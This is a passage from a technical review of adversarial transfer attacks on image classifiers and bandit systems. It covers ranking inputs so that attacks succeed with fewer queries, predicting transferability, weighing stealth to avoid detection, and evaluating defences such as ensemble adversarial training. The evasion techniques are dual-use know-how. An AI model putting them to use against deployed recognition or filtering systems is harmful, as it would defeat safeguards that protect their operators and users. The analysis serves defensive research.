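With the ordinary networks as surrogates, ordering the images reduced the number of queries needed for ten successes by about 80%. The reduction shrank to 56% for 50 successes, as the attacker used up the easy images. Better surrogates helped about as much as ordering did. With adversarially trained networks, which resembled this victim more closely, the attacker needed 26.0 queries for ten successes even in random order.

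Suya and colleagues also tried ordering the images by margin, the gap between the local models' two highest scores, and found no significant difference from ordering them by the number of PGD steps. This is evidence that the margin alone can work well in practice, although it fails badly in the three-input example. Gradient sums may vary less among real images than in that example.

Ordering saved even more queries in the second phase, where some inputs need a handful of queries and others need thousands. The attacker can calculate the victim's margin for each perturbed image from the scores returned by the single query in the first phase. With the ordinary networks, finding ten more successes took 1,248 queries when the attacker started with the smallest margins, 3,465 when it ordered the inputs by local PGD steps, and 26,336 in random order.

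The order in which the attacker tries images accounts for only a minor part of the paper's most striking difference, between 20.4 and 24,054 queries for ten successes. The attacker who needed 24,054 queries picked images at random and made up to 4,000 queries on each before moving to the next, instead of first submitting one perturbed version of every image. The comparison between 20.4 and 100.8 queries isolates the effect of ordering.

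The same caution applies to ImageNet, where the attack targeted the least likely class and the pool held 100 images. The two-phase attack needed 28 queries for its first success, compared with 15,046 for an attacker who worked through the images one at a time. But about three of the 100 perturbed images transferred directly, so an attacker submitting them in random order would reach the first one after about 25 queries on average. The ordering did somewhat better on the second success, which took 38.6 queries, compared with about 50 expected in random order.

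On ImageNet, too, an unmodified image's scores can be a poor guide to how hard it is to attack. When the attacker skipped the transfer phase and ordered the original images by the victim's scores, the first success took 32,490 queries, compared with 22,178 in random order. For ten successes, however, the ordering reduced the total from 421,365 queries to 257,594. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet models fit natural photographs too closely for their scores to indicate how hard an attack will be, and that the scores become more informative once the image has been perturbed.

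### Success, damage and detection

An attacker who picks only the easiest inputs may cause errors that do little harm. Many of the adversarial images that Ozbulak and colleagues made were assigned to a class very similar to the original, as often happens with untargeted errors. The easiest inputs may also be the ones on which a defender would notice an attack.

Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, tried to balance these concerns. They attack a contextual bandit, a system that repeatedly chooses among several options, such as restaurants to recommend, and learns from the resulting reward. Because a bandit isn't a classifier, the numerical results don't apply to FGSM attacks on images, but the attacker faces a similar choice about which inputs to perturb. The attacker sees the description of the options in each round, trains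 a surrogate on the bandit's past choices, and may alter the descriptions in only 200 of 5,000 rounds.

The attacker gives each round three scores between 0 and 1. The success score is the share of earlier attacks on similar inputs that worked. The impact score is the surrogate's estimate of the gap between the best option and the worst. The stealth score estimates how far a defence would trust the input. The overall score is the lowest of the three after weighting:

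$$v(x) = \min_j\, \omega_j f_j(x) .$$

With equal weights, an input that scores 0.9 for success, 0.8 for impact and 0.1 for stealth gets 0.1 overall, while one that scores 0.5 on all three gets 0.5. An average would rank the first input higher, even though the defender would probably catch the attack. The paper raises a score's weight to make that score matter more, but under this formula a larger weight makes the score less likely to be the lowest and so less likely to determine the overall score.

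This attacker can't sort the whole pool in advance because the inputs arrive one at a time. The method therefore compares each input's score with the scores of those seen so far. If the attacker has enough attacks left for 4% of the remaining rounds, it attacks only inputs that score in the top 4%.

On data from the review site Yelp, against a bandit designed to resist corrupted inputs, the results were:

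| How the attacker chose rounds | Success rate | Detection rate | Reward the victim lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.25 | 0.27 | 289 |
| By success and impact | 0.40 | 0.28 | 601 |
| By success, impact and stealth | 0.42 | 0.19 | 673 |

Choosing rounds by success and impact accounted for most of the additional damage. Adding stealth lowered the detection rate by about a third and hardly changed the success rate. Telikani and Gandomi report that an attacker who saw all 5,000 rounds in advance and chose the best 200 would have caused a loss of 712, only slightly more than the full method caused. These comparisons are most reliable within a single experiment, because the paper gives losses of 673, 573 and 393 in different places for what appears to be the same method, data, victim and number of attacks.

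### What a study should report about its inputs

Researchers who can't attack all of ImageNet usually attack a sample, most often of 1,000 images. To test how much the choice of sample matters, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of that size from their 19,025 images. They report that the transfer rate for the same attack, surrogate and victim differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between samples. Their detailed results show a slightly wider gap for PGD against SqueezeNet, from 41.2% to 54.8%.

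A difference that large would be very unusual between two random samples. If an attack succeeds on 45% of images, the rate in a random sample of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and two samples will usually differ by less than three. But the highest and lowest of 10,000 samples should be about 12 points apart by chance, close to the difference the researchers found. Liu and colleagues and Maho and colleagues each used 100 images, so their rates are less reliable, with a standard deviation of about five points.

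A non-random sample can distort the results much more than a random one. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, PGD transferred 5.4% of the time on the hardest tenth of the images and 73.2% on the easiest tenth. A paper could report either figure as the attack's success rate. Readers need to know where the inputs came from, which ones the researchers excluded, how they chose among the rest and how many they used. A published list of the images is even better, because others can then test a new attack on the same ones.

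Ozbulak and colleagues suggest removing the images with the highest and lowest probability ratios, which reduced the largest difference between samples from 12.5 points to 7.6. This makes benchmarks more stable, but it also discards the images that an attacker free to choose would use. Reporting separate success rates for easy, average and hard images would keep that information. The rate for the easiest images matters for a service that accepts any upload from strangers, while the rate for faces about as difficult as his own matters for the man at the door camera.

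## Can the attacker tell in advance which inputs will succeed?

An attacker who gets only one attempt needs to know beforehand whether it will work. Two papers that share an author, Yuval Elovici, disagree about whether that is possible. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that an attacker cannot predict in practice whether a given adversarial example will transfer, even when missing only the victim's weights. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, rank candidates before submitting any, and report that the highest-ranked nearly always succeed.

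### A hundred victims that differ only by chance

Katzir and Elovici gave their attacker the victim's architecture, training data and training algorithm. The surrogate and the victims differed only in their random initial weights. On MNIST digits, they trained one convolutional surrogate and 100 victims, and made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 source images. They then tested all 100,000 examples on every victim and recorded the share of victims that each example fooled.

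On average, an example fooled 8% of the victims. Only 2% of the victims gave the same wrong class as the surrogate, which the paper calls targeted transfer. In a second experiment, with VGG-19 networks and 100 source images from CIFAR-10, the averages were 36% for fooling a victim and 23% for targeted transfer. Hardly any example fooled every victim.

In the third experiment, Katzir and Elovici made matching sets of examples on two surrogates with identical attack settings, and checked how often the two versions of an example had the same result. The versions agreed 80% of the time for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted transfer, but mostly because both failed. After the researchers removed the examples that had fooled no victim, agreement fell to 27% and 14%.

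The fourth experiment replaced the MNIST victims with 100 random forests, so the attacker knew the training data but not the algorithm. Average transfer rose from 8% to 74%. But an example's success against the neural networks was only weakly correlated (0.24) with its success against the forests, so tests on networks would have poorly predicted which examples fooled the forests.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer poses little threat to real-world systems. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) still cites them for the claim that reliably predicting transfer is nearly impossible.

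### What the same results let an attacker predict

The measurements suggest a better outlook for the attacker. The next table gives the average share of victims fooled, the standard deviation across all examples, and the standard deviation across examples made from the same source image. The last column gives the largest standard deviation possible for each average $m$, which is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$.

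| Victims | Average share fooled | Spread across all examples | Average spread within one source image | Largest possible spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, MNIST | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| VGG-19 networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Random forests, MNIST | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

On MNIST, examples made from the same image had nearly the same success, but success varied widely between images. An attacker who can identify the images whose examples tend to succeed therefore knows most of what is needed to choose well. Katzir and Elovici notice this pattern and call transfer "local", but they also write that each example's transferability is independent of all others, which their own figures contradict.

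The CIFAR-10 row is even more favourable to the attacker. The reported spread of 0.45 is close to the 0.48 that would result if 36% of the examples had fooled every victim and the rest had fooled none, so most examples must have fooled either nearly all the victims or nearly none. In the extreme case, the attacker could identify the successful examples by testing each one once on another model of the same kind. If every example had instead fooled exactly 36% of the victims, the spread would be zero and no example would be a better choice than another.

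This puts a limit on how often a well-informed attacker would guess wrong. Let $q$ be the share of victims that an example fools. An attacker who knows $q$ and bets on the likelier outcome is wrong with probability $\min(q, 1-q)$, which is never more than $2q(1-q)$. With $m$ as the average of $q$ and $s$ as its spread across all examples, the average of this limit is

$$2\big(m(1-m) - s^2\big) = 2\,(0.2304 - 0.2025) \approx 0.056 .$$

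The attacker would therefore predict at least 94% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 64% for always predicting failure. To estimate $q$, the attacker would have to train many more models with the victim's architecture and data, both of which the attacker in this experiment has. For MNIST, the same calculation does not guarantee any improvement over always predicting failure, because success is so rare.

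The low agreement between surrogates is also weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment compared two different examples, one from each surrogate, whereas an attacker wants to know whether a single example will also succeed on another model. The agreement figure also excludes cases where both examples failed, even though predicting failures helps an attacker decide which examples to leave out. If the paper counted agreement victim by victim, its untargeted figures imply that each surrogate's examples succeeded about 17% of the time. If successes at that rate were unrelated, the surrogates would agree in only about 10% of the cases where at least one succeeded, so the observed 27% is well above chance.

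### Examples that barely cross the boundary

The attack in these experiments makes prediction unusually hard because it produces examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary. HopSkipJump starts from an image in the wrong class and moves in a straight line towards the source image until it reaches the boundary. It then moves along the boundary, looking for the point closest to the source image. Katzir and Elovici wrote a faster version that uses the surrogate's gradients, but its examples are also very close to the boundary.

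Even a slight shift in the victim's boundary can decide whether such an example succeeds. The search also tends to find places where the surrogate's boundary is unusually close to the source image, and a retrained model's boundary may not be as close there. That may be why transfer on MNIST averaged only 8%, when small random shifts of the boundary in either direction would give a rate closer to 50%.

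An FGSM attacker normally uses the whole perturbation budget, so an example that fools the surrogate can end up well past the surrogate's boundary and still fool the victim if the victim's boundary is somewhat farther out. Katzir and Elovici did not vary the size of the perturbation, so we can't tell from their experiments how predictable full-budget FGSM examples are.

### Ranking by expected transferability

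Levy and colleagues accept that the attacker can't be certain about a single victim, and estimate a probability instead. Let $F$ be the set of all models that the victim might be, given what the attacker knows. The expected transferability of an adversarial example $x'$ with true class $y$ is the probability that it fools a model drawn at random from this set:

$$S(x') = \Pr_{f\sim F}\big[f(x') \ne y\big].$$

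$F$ gets smaller as the attacker learns more about the victim. An attacker who knows the architecture and the data needs to consider only the models that this combination could produce, as in Katzir and Elovici's first three experiments.

Nobody can test every model in $F$, so the attacker trains or downloads a few. One surrogate produces the adversarial examples, and the others only rank them. The simplest estimate of $S$ is the share of ranking models that an example fools, but with three models this can take only four values, and many examples will tie for first place. Levy and colleagues therefore use the probability $p_j(y \mid x')$ that each of the $n$ ranking models still gives the true class:

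$$\hat S(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1 - p_j(y \mid x')\big).$$

Suppose two examples fool all three ranking models. The models assign the true class probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 on the first example, and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 on the second. The scores are 0.65 and 0.94, so the attacker submits the second example, which would still work with a larger difference between the ranking models and the victim.

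Suya and colleagues had already sorted inputs by how many local models each one fooled, but they had also used those models to compute the perturbations. A perturbation may fool such a model only because the attack overfitted to it. Ranking the inputs with separate models avoids this problem.

In their first test, Levy and colleagues used ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet as both surrogate and victim, a setup close to the one Katzir and Elovici describe. PGD with a budget of 1/255 fooled the surrogate on 98% of the images and the victim on about 20%. Ranking the images with three other models raised the success rate among the top-ranked images, and ranking by the probability-based score worked better than ranking by the number of models fooled.

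The main experiments, on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and road signs, tested attackers who did not know the victim's architecture. The experiments counted only images that the victim had classified correctly before the attack. The table shows untargeted success rates on ImageNet, in per cent, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Victim | PGD, all images | PGD, top 5% | PGD, top 20% | FGSM, top 5% | FGSM, top 20% |
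|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (transformer) | 21.4 | 97.4 | 79.1 | 97.9 | 81.1 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 19.6 | 95.1 | 74.8 | 95.6 | 76.3 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 27.4 | 98.8 | 86.9 | 98.7 | 88.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 35.5 | 99.0 | 91.4 | 99.4 | 92.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 39.1 | 99.6 | 94.6 | 99.7 | 95.7 |

An attacker who could see the victim's predictions and pick the inputs that succeed would score 100% in every ranked PGD column, except for 98.1% on the top 20% of images against Swin-S. Ranking without access to the victim came close to this upper bound for the top 5% of images and fell further short for the top 20%. Across all 25 pairings of surrogate and victim on ImageNet, PGD succeeded on 20% to 60% of all images and on 93% to 100% of the top 5%.

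FGSM did slightly better than PGD on the top 20% in all 25 pairings. This fits the earlier evidence that single-step attacks can transfer better than multi-step ones. But the paper gives the unranked success rate only for PGD, so it is unclear whether ranking helps FGSM more or FGSM transferred better from the start.

The gain also depends on having many inputs to choose from. An advertiser who kept only the top 5% of a hundred draft emails could send five. The results were erratic on the road signs, where the training set had only about 2,100 images. Some FGSM success rates for the top 5% were exactly 0% and others exactly 100%, which suggests that the group contained only one or two images.

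Levy and colleagues compared their score with two simpler ones that need only the surrogate. One, adapted from Ozbulak and colleagues' work on fragile images, was the surrogate's confidence on the unmodified image. The other was how much random noise changed that confidence. These simpler rankings were useful in only 45 of 100 combinations of dataset, surrogate and victim, and only for choosing the single best image. According to Levy and colleagues, the earlier work used the victim's own outputs, which would explain why confidence looked more informative there.

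### Choosing the perturbation when the input is fixed

Ranking inputs doesn't help an attacker who must alter a particular patient's scan or get his own face past a camera. That attacker can still perturb the same image in many ways and submit the version with the highest expected transferability.

Levy and colleagues tested whether the attacker gains by choosing among perturbations of the same image. They made 27 PGD perturbations for each of 100 images per dataset, with random starting points and varying step sizes and numbers of steps. They report that choosing the best one improved transfer "modestly in many situations", much less than ranking images did. The MNIST results of Katzir and Elovici would suggest this, because the choice hardly matters if different perturbations of the same image succeed about equally often. Their CIFAR-10 results, with a spread of 0.19 within one image, leave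 more room for improvement.

The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the method as remarkably effective for a single specific sample. The strongest figures behind that claim come from choosing the best perturbation for every image and then ranking the images. On ImageNet, success among the top 5% of images, only five images in each test, was 80% to 100%, compared with 19% to 60% without ranking. An attacker with one fixed image could not choose a higher-ranked one.

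Some of the modest gain may have come from ranking larger perturbations higher. The budget was 4/255 for most datasets, but ten steps of 0.1/255 can move a pixel only 1/255 from its random starting point, so some perturbations may have used more of the budget than others. An FGSM attacker would use the full budget every time, but basic FGSM gives only one perturbation per image and surrogate. To choose between perturbations, the attacker would need several surrogates or a random starting point.

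### Shared and individual weaknesses

A third study helps explain why both papers could be partly right. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) trained small networks to predict which images FGSM could cause a model to misclassify with a perturbation below 0.05, or about 13/255. They used three models to train these networks and tested the predictions on a fourth with a different architecture, a wide ResNet.

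The F1 score measures a detector's accuracy by combining the share of flagged images that were easy to attack with the share of easy-to-attack images that it flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. For the unseen model, the detectors scored 0.683 on CIFAR-10 and 0.874 on CIFAR-100. Simply averaging the three known models' confidence did almost as well, at 0.681 and 0.851.

For images that were easy to attack on the unseen model but on none of the other three, the scores fell to 0.006 and 0.018. Such images are rare, which lowers any detector's score, but even the unseen model's own confidence was hardly better at identifying them. An attacker can predict weaknesses that many models share but has almost no way to find those that exist only in the victim. Expected transferability ranks examples by how well they exploit shared weaknesses. Changing the random seed affects the weaknesses specific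 to one model, and an example that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary is especially likely to depend on these.

Raina and Gales computed each perturbation on the model it was meant to fool, so their experiment measures how vulnerable an image is, not whether a perturbation transfers. Their results suggest that an attacker can use FGSM to find vulnerable images even when planning a different attack. Ranking the images by the smallest perturbation needed gave a similar order for FGSM and PGD, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.95.

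### Tests since 2025

Newer work aims to choose inputs with less computation. Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, count how many entries of an input's loss gradient are zero after clipping, and find that inputs with few zeros tend to be more vulnerable. Their method needs only one surrogate. The finding also fits the selection rule for FGSM, in which an input with larger gradients needs a smaller perturbation budget.

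Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, rank images without the surrogate. Their measure, object texture intensity, adds up the strength of the edges and texture inside the outline of an image's main object. Images with small, smooth objects get low scores and are the easiest to attack. The attacker still needs the outline, which can come from manual labels or a segmentation network.

On ImageNet, choosing the tenth of the images with the lowest scores raised the average success rate of untargeted attacks by 13.39% (presumably percentage points) over random choice, and that of targeted attacks by 6.79%. However, Liang and colleagues ranked all 50,000 validation images, and their formula counts any wrong answer after an untargeted attack as a success, even if the victim had already misclassified the image. They note that small objects and weak textures make images hard to classify, so some of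 the untargeted gain probably comes from errors that the attack did not cause. This problem affects the targeted gain less, because an ordinary mistake rarely matches the attacker's chosen class.

The deepfake study by Mamede and colleagues shows how much an attacker with a fixed image might gain from choosing the right perturbation. When they allowed perturbations from any of the 59 other detectors and from both attack methods, at least one version fooled the victim for 96.37% of the images on average. The 64.48% reported earlier came from a stricter selection of surrogates. Both figures depend on seeing the victim's outputs before choosing, so they are upper limits on what a ranking method could achieve.

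Their results also suggest which models to use for ranking. With the other factors held fixed, AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, transferred 22 percentage points more often when the surrogate had the victim's exact architecture. Shared training data added three points. With the other attack, a version of Carlini and Wagner's that also optimises over small rotations and shifts of the image, shared pretraining added 21 points, shared training data 19 and the same architecture 13. An attacker's best guess at $F$ may therefore need to match the victim on different properties for different attacks. Mamede and colleagues did not test whether such models also rank examples better, but they have released the images and all the pairwise results, so other researchers could test this.

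### What a failed attempt costs

Katzir and Elovici's practical argument concerns attackers who can't risk failure. They describe a fugitive who wants to get past an airport's face-recognition system and would not go if the chance of detection were 20%. A state-sponsored spy who has spent months preparing an operation would be similarly reluctant to risk exposing it.

Let success be worth 1 to the attacker and let a failed attempt cost $L$. If the attack succeeds with probability $p$, its expected value is $p - (1-p)L$, which is positive only when

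$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} .$$

The next table gives this threshold and the expected value of one attempt at three success rates. The first rate is close to the unranked rate against Swin-S, and the last is close to the rate for the top 5%.

| Cost of failure | Success rate needed | Value at 20% | Value at 80% | Value at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any above 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
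| 4 | 80% | −3.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 95.2% | −15.80 | −3.20 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −79.80 | −19.20 | −4.05 |

An attack with a 20% chance of success is worthwhile only if the loss from failure is less than a quarter of the gain from success. At 80%, the attacker can accept a loss of up to four times the gain, and at 95%, up to 19 times. Ranking inputs therefore makes transfer attractive to many attackers who would otherwise not attempt it, but it does not help an attacker whose loss from failure is a hundred times the gain.

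Katzir and Elovici say that the airport attacker needs absolute certainty. No method of getting past a guard or a camera offers that, so an attacker who needed it would never travel. A real fugitive would compare the perturbation with a forged passport or another route. Still, the example supports their side, because the fugitive has only one face and can't use the large gains from choosing among inputs. Levy and colleagues also use an airport to motivate their method, although it offers such an attacker only the modest gain from choosing among perturbations.

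The costs are very different for a spammer. If a blocked email costs a hundredth of what a delivered one earns, a success rate above 1% is enough to make a profit, and ranking the emails by their chance of success only saves effort. Katzir and Elovici's argument doesn't apply to this attacker, so it can't support their broader conclusion that transfer poses little threat to real-world systems.

An attacker who can tolerate some failures but not many needs a reliable estimate of the success rate, and a ranking gives only an order. The attacker can get an estimate by setting aside one of their own models as a pretend victim and counting how many top-ranked examples fool it. This works only if the real victim resembles the attacker's models, and the weak correlation between neural networks and random forests shows how wrong the estimate could be. Suppose a success gains 1, a failure loses 20,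 and the attacker estimates a 98% success rate from the pretend victim. The expected gain per attempt is then 0.58, but if the true rate is 90%, the attacker loses 1.10 per attempt on average.

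## Which defences hold against perturbations made on a surrogate?

An attacker who tests perturbations on a pretend victim will overestimate their success if developers have trained the real victim to resist them. The oldest way to do this is adversarial training, which takes the least compute when it uses FGSM examples. A model trained this way usually resists FGSM perturbations computed on itself, but it resists those computed on a surrogate much less well.

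### How training on FGSM examples goes wrong

Ideally, training would minimise the loss at the worst point within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Finding the worst point is expensive, so developers use the point that FGSM reaches instead. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this shortcut allows two very different solutions. The model can become robust, so that no point within the budget has a high loss. Or its loss surface can bend sharply near each image, so that the gradient there is useless and FGSM lands on a harmless point while high losses remain nearby. They call the second solution degenerate.

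Suppose that raising one pixel by 0.1 brings the target model's loss to 3, while lowering it by 0.1 brings the loss to 0.1, so FGSM should raise the pixel. If the loss dips slightly over the first 0.001 of the increase before it climbs, the gradient at the source image is negative, and FGSM lowers the pixel instead, which gives a loss of only 0.1. A surrogate without that dip has a positive gradient, so an attacker who uses the surrogate's gradient raises the pixel and brings the target's loss to 3.

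Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect in two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, one of them from Kurakin and colleagues. They used the one-step attack towards the least likely class, with a budget of 16/256, on 10,000 images. The table shows error rates in per cent.

| Victim | Unmodified images | Attack computed on the victim | Attack computed on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 22.0 | 69.6 | 35.1–43.8 |
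| Inception v3, adversarial training | 22.0 | 26.6 | 35.2–36.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary training | 19.6 | 50.7 | 30.8–38.0 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial training | 19.8 | 21.4 | 25.7–31.0 |

Using the victim's weights makes a one-step attack far more effective against the ordinary networks but less effective against the adversarially trained ones.

Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 were also weaker against undefended networks, causing a 31.1% error rate on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training had therefore weakened the attack, as expected if training had reached the degenerate solution.

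Adding a random step before the gradient step restored much of the attack's strength. When Tramèr and colleagues used half the perturbation budget for a random step and the other half for a gradient step from the new point, the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random start raised it to only 58.3%. The network's gradients were larger on average than those of the ordinary version, so the gradient step alone was weak because of their direction.

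On MNIST, with true FGSM and a budget of 0.3, one adversarially trained network misclassified 3.7% of examples computed on itself, 11.9% of those computed on an undefended network with the same architecture, and 29.3% of those computed on a different architecture. This attacker therefore did better with a surrogate whose architecture differed from the victim's. One network was an exception, making more errors on its own FGSM examples (11.6%) than on any transferred ones. It was trained with input pixels randomly blanked out, which probably made the perturbations more varied.

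### Adding perturbations from other models

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, computes some of the training perturbations on other models, whose weights are frozen. The developers first train or download a few of these models. For each training batch, they randomly pick either the current model or a frozen one, compute one-step perturbations on it for half the images, and train the current model to label both the perturbed and unperturbed images correctly. Changes to the current model's loss surface don't weaken the perturbations computed on the frozen models.

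They tested the result with 20 attacks transferred from models not used in training. The next table gives error rates in per cent for Inception v3. The last column shows the error rate under the most damaging of those attacks.

| Training | Unmodified images | One-step attack computed on the victim | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
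| Ensemble adversarial, two frozen models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Ensemble adversarial, three frozen models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

A one-step attack computed on the victim itself ranks the three defended networks in the reverse order of their robustness to perturbations made on a surrogate, so the network that looks safest in that test is the easiest to fool with a surrogate.

The best network, an Inception-ResNet v2, misclassified 20.2% of unmodified images and 27.0% under the worst transferred attack. It won the first development round of a 2017 defence competition against 69 other entries. The final winner used a different defence and averaged 95.3% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. Another entry, which randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network, was at least 53.6% accurate against every attack.

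FGSM attacks were the strongest in the 2017 tests because the iterative attacks of the time transferred poorly, but stronger attacks soon followed. An updated version of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that an attack from 2020 reduced the accuracy of even the best network in the comparison to 22%.

### Adding perturbations from earlier snapshots

Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, found that FGSM-trained networks were vulnerable to FGSM examples from their own earlier versions. They call such attacks "gray-box" when the snapshot and the victim share an architecture and a training procedure but have different weights. They also use the term for snapshots of other networks. Their defence uses the snapshots as a free supply of surrogates:

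1. During training, the developers save a copy of the model each time the training loss has fallen by another 0.2, and stop once it drops below 0.5. Later copies would be too similar to be useful.
2. In each batch, they replace some images with FGSM examples from the current model and others with FGSM examples from a saved copy.
3. They use one saved copy for a quarter of an epoch, then move on to the next, and start again after the last.

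To test a finished model, Vivek and colleagues computed FGSM examples on snapshots from across training and recorded the lowest accuracy. The results for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in a hundred classes, were as follows, in per cent:

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.8 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 70.0 | 62.3 | 44.0 | 18.6 |
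| Ensemble adversarial (best of three versions) | 65.7 | 56.1 | 37.4 | 16.0 |
| Gray-box adversarial | 70.8 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 67.4 |

The last row looks too good because accuracy rises from 65.4% at 8/255 to 67.4% at 16/255. Every perturbation allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so the true worst-case accuracy cannot rise, and FGSM must have missed more damaging perturbations. Vivek and colleagues describe such a rise as characteristic of label leaking, in which a network infers the correct label from the perturbation. They tested only one-step attacks, made with the kind of snapshots that their own method trains on, so the table doesn't show how the defence would perform against a momentum attack from a separate surrogate.

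### Training models whose gradients disagree

Another approach accepts that each network can be fooled and tries to prevent one perturbation from fooling several at once. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, train a group of networks that classify together and add a penalty for gradient alignment. If $c_{ab}$ is the cosine between the loss gradients of networks $a$ and $b$, the penalty is

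$$\log \sum_{a<b} \exp(c_{ab}),$$

a smooth substitute for the largest cosine in the group.

Misaligning the networks' gradients gives only limited protection. Suppose five networks have gradients of equal length, all at right angles to each other, and the attack is limited by straight-line distance. A step along the sum of the gradients raises each network's loss by $1/\sqrt5$, or about 45%, as much as a step of the same length aimed at that network alone. An attacker with the weights could make up for this with a perturbation about 2.2 times as large. To rule out every small step that raises all five losses, some of the gradients must cancel when added with positive weights, for example because two of them point in opposite directions.

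Kariyappa and Qureshi's attacker knows the architecture and the training data but not the weights. The surrogate is a separately trained group of five networks. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-20 groups on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255).

| Training of the victim group | Unmodified images | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9 | 28.8 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
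| Diversity | 84.0 | 58.4 | 67.7 | 50.0 |
| Ensemble adversarial | 87.9 | 70.9 | 79.6 | 66.5 |
| Both | 84.7 | 74.9 | 79.7 | 74.1 |

Diversity training helped less than ensemble adversarial training and reduced accuracy on unmodified images more. With three times the budget, the momentum attack reduced the diversity-trained group's accuracy to 11.7%. The table also supports the earlier advice on when to take many steps. I-FGSM did more damage than FGSM to the ordinary group, which closely matched the surrogate, but less to all the defended groups.

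In the later tests reported in *DVERGE* (2020), a diversity-trained group of five networks correctly classified 91.1% of unmodified images, 32.2% at the smallest perturbation budget and 0.5% at the third-smallest. These were probably white-box attacks, which the method was not designed to stop. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examined three ways of making a group diverse, including DVERGE's, and found that the members resisted perturbations made on one another, although none was robust by itself. *TRS* (2021) points out that Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty acts only on the cosine between gradients, and also requires the loss surfaces to be smooth. Without smoothness, gradients that point in different directions at the source image may still align a short distance away.

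### Does it help to keep the defence secret?

A developer could also hide whether a model is defended. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* measures how much knowing this helps an attacker, using nine transfer attacks and 181 models. On CIFAR-10, defended victims misclassified 12.3% of unmodified images. The average attack raised this to 14.8% with undefended surrogates and to between 19.4% and 21.3% with defended ones. Undefended victims misclassified 77.4% of attacked images with undefended surrogates and at most 28.2% with defended ones. An attacker therefore does best by using a defended surrogate only when the victim is defended.

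The next table shows the resulting game for one momentum-based attack on ImageNet. The figures are the victim's error rates in per cent.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 34.8 | 36.4 |

If the developer announces that the model is defended, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and causes 36.4% errors. If the choice is secret, the developer can keep the attacker guessing by sometimes deploying an undefended model. The best probability $p$ of doing so makes both surrogates equally good:

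$$58.2\,p + 30.0\,(1-p) = 34.8\,p + 36.4\,(1-p).$$

This gives a $p$ of about 21.5% and an error rate of 36.1%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by about a third of a percentage point. It helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy lowered the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

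An attacker who always uses undefended surrogates loses much more, 12.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ImageNet. Secrecy therefore helps mainly against attackers who wrongly assume that the victim is undefended, which a competent attacker would not do. The experiment did not measure the value of hiding how a defence works, which may be greater. In the SHIELD study, an attacker who knew the defence lowered accuracy by about eight points more than one who did not.

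### One broken defence can expose others

Hiding a defence's details helps less if similar defences share its weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) finds that they often do, most clearly among purifiers, which filter, compress or regenerate an image before classification. The researchers placed eight purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50. A PGD attack computed without the purifiers, with a budget of 4/255, succeeded on 16% of images on average. When they computed the attack through a ninth purifier, a fast image generator with three denoising steps, the average rose to 79%.

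This attacker had the classifier's weights but not the purifier, so the figures apply to "gray-box" attacks in which only the defence is secret. An attacker without the weights would probably do worse. Success also depended heavily on the surrogate purifier. Against DiffPure, a purifier based on an image-generating model, the success rate was 63.6% with the ninth purifier as the surrogate but 7.4% with a simple blurring filter.

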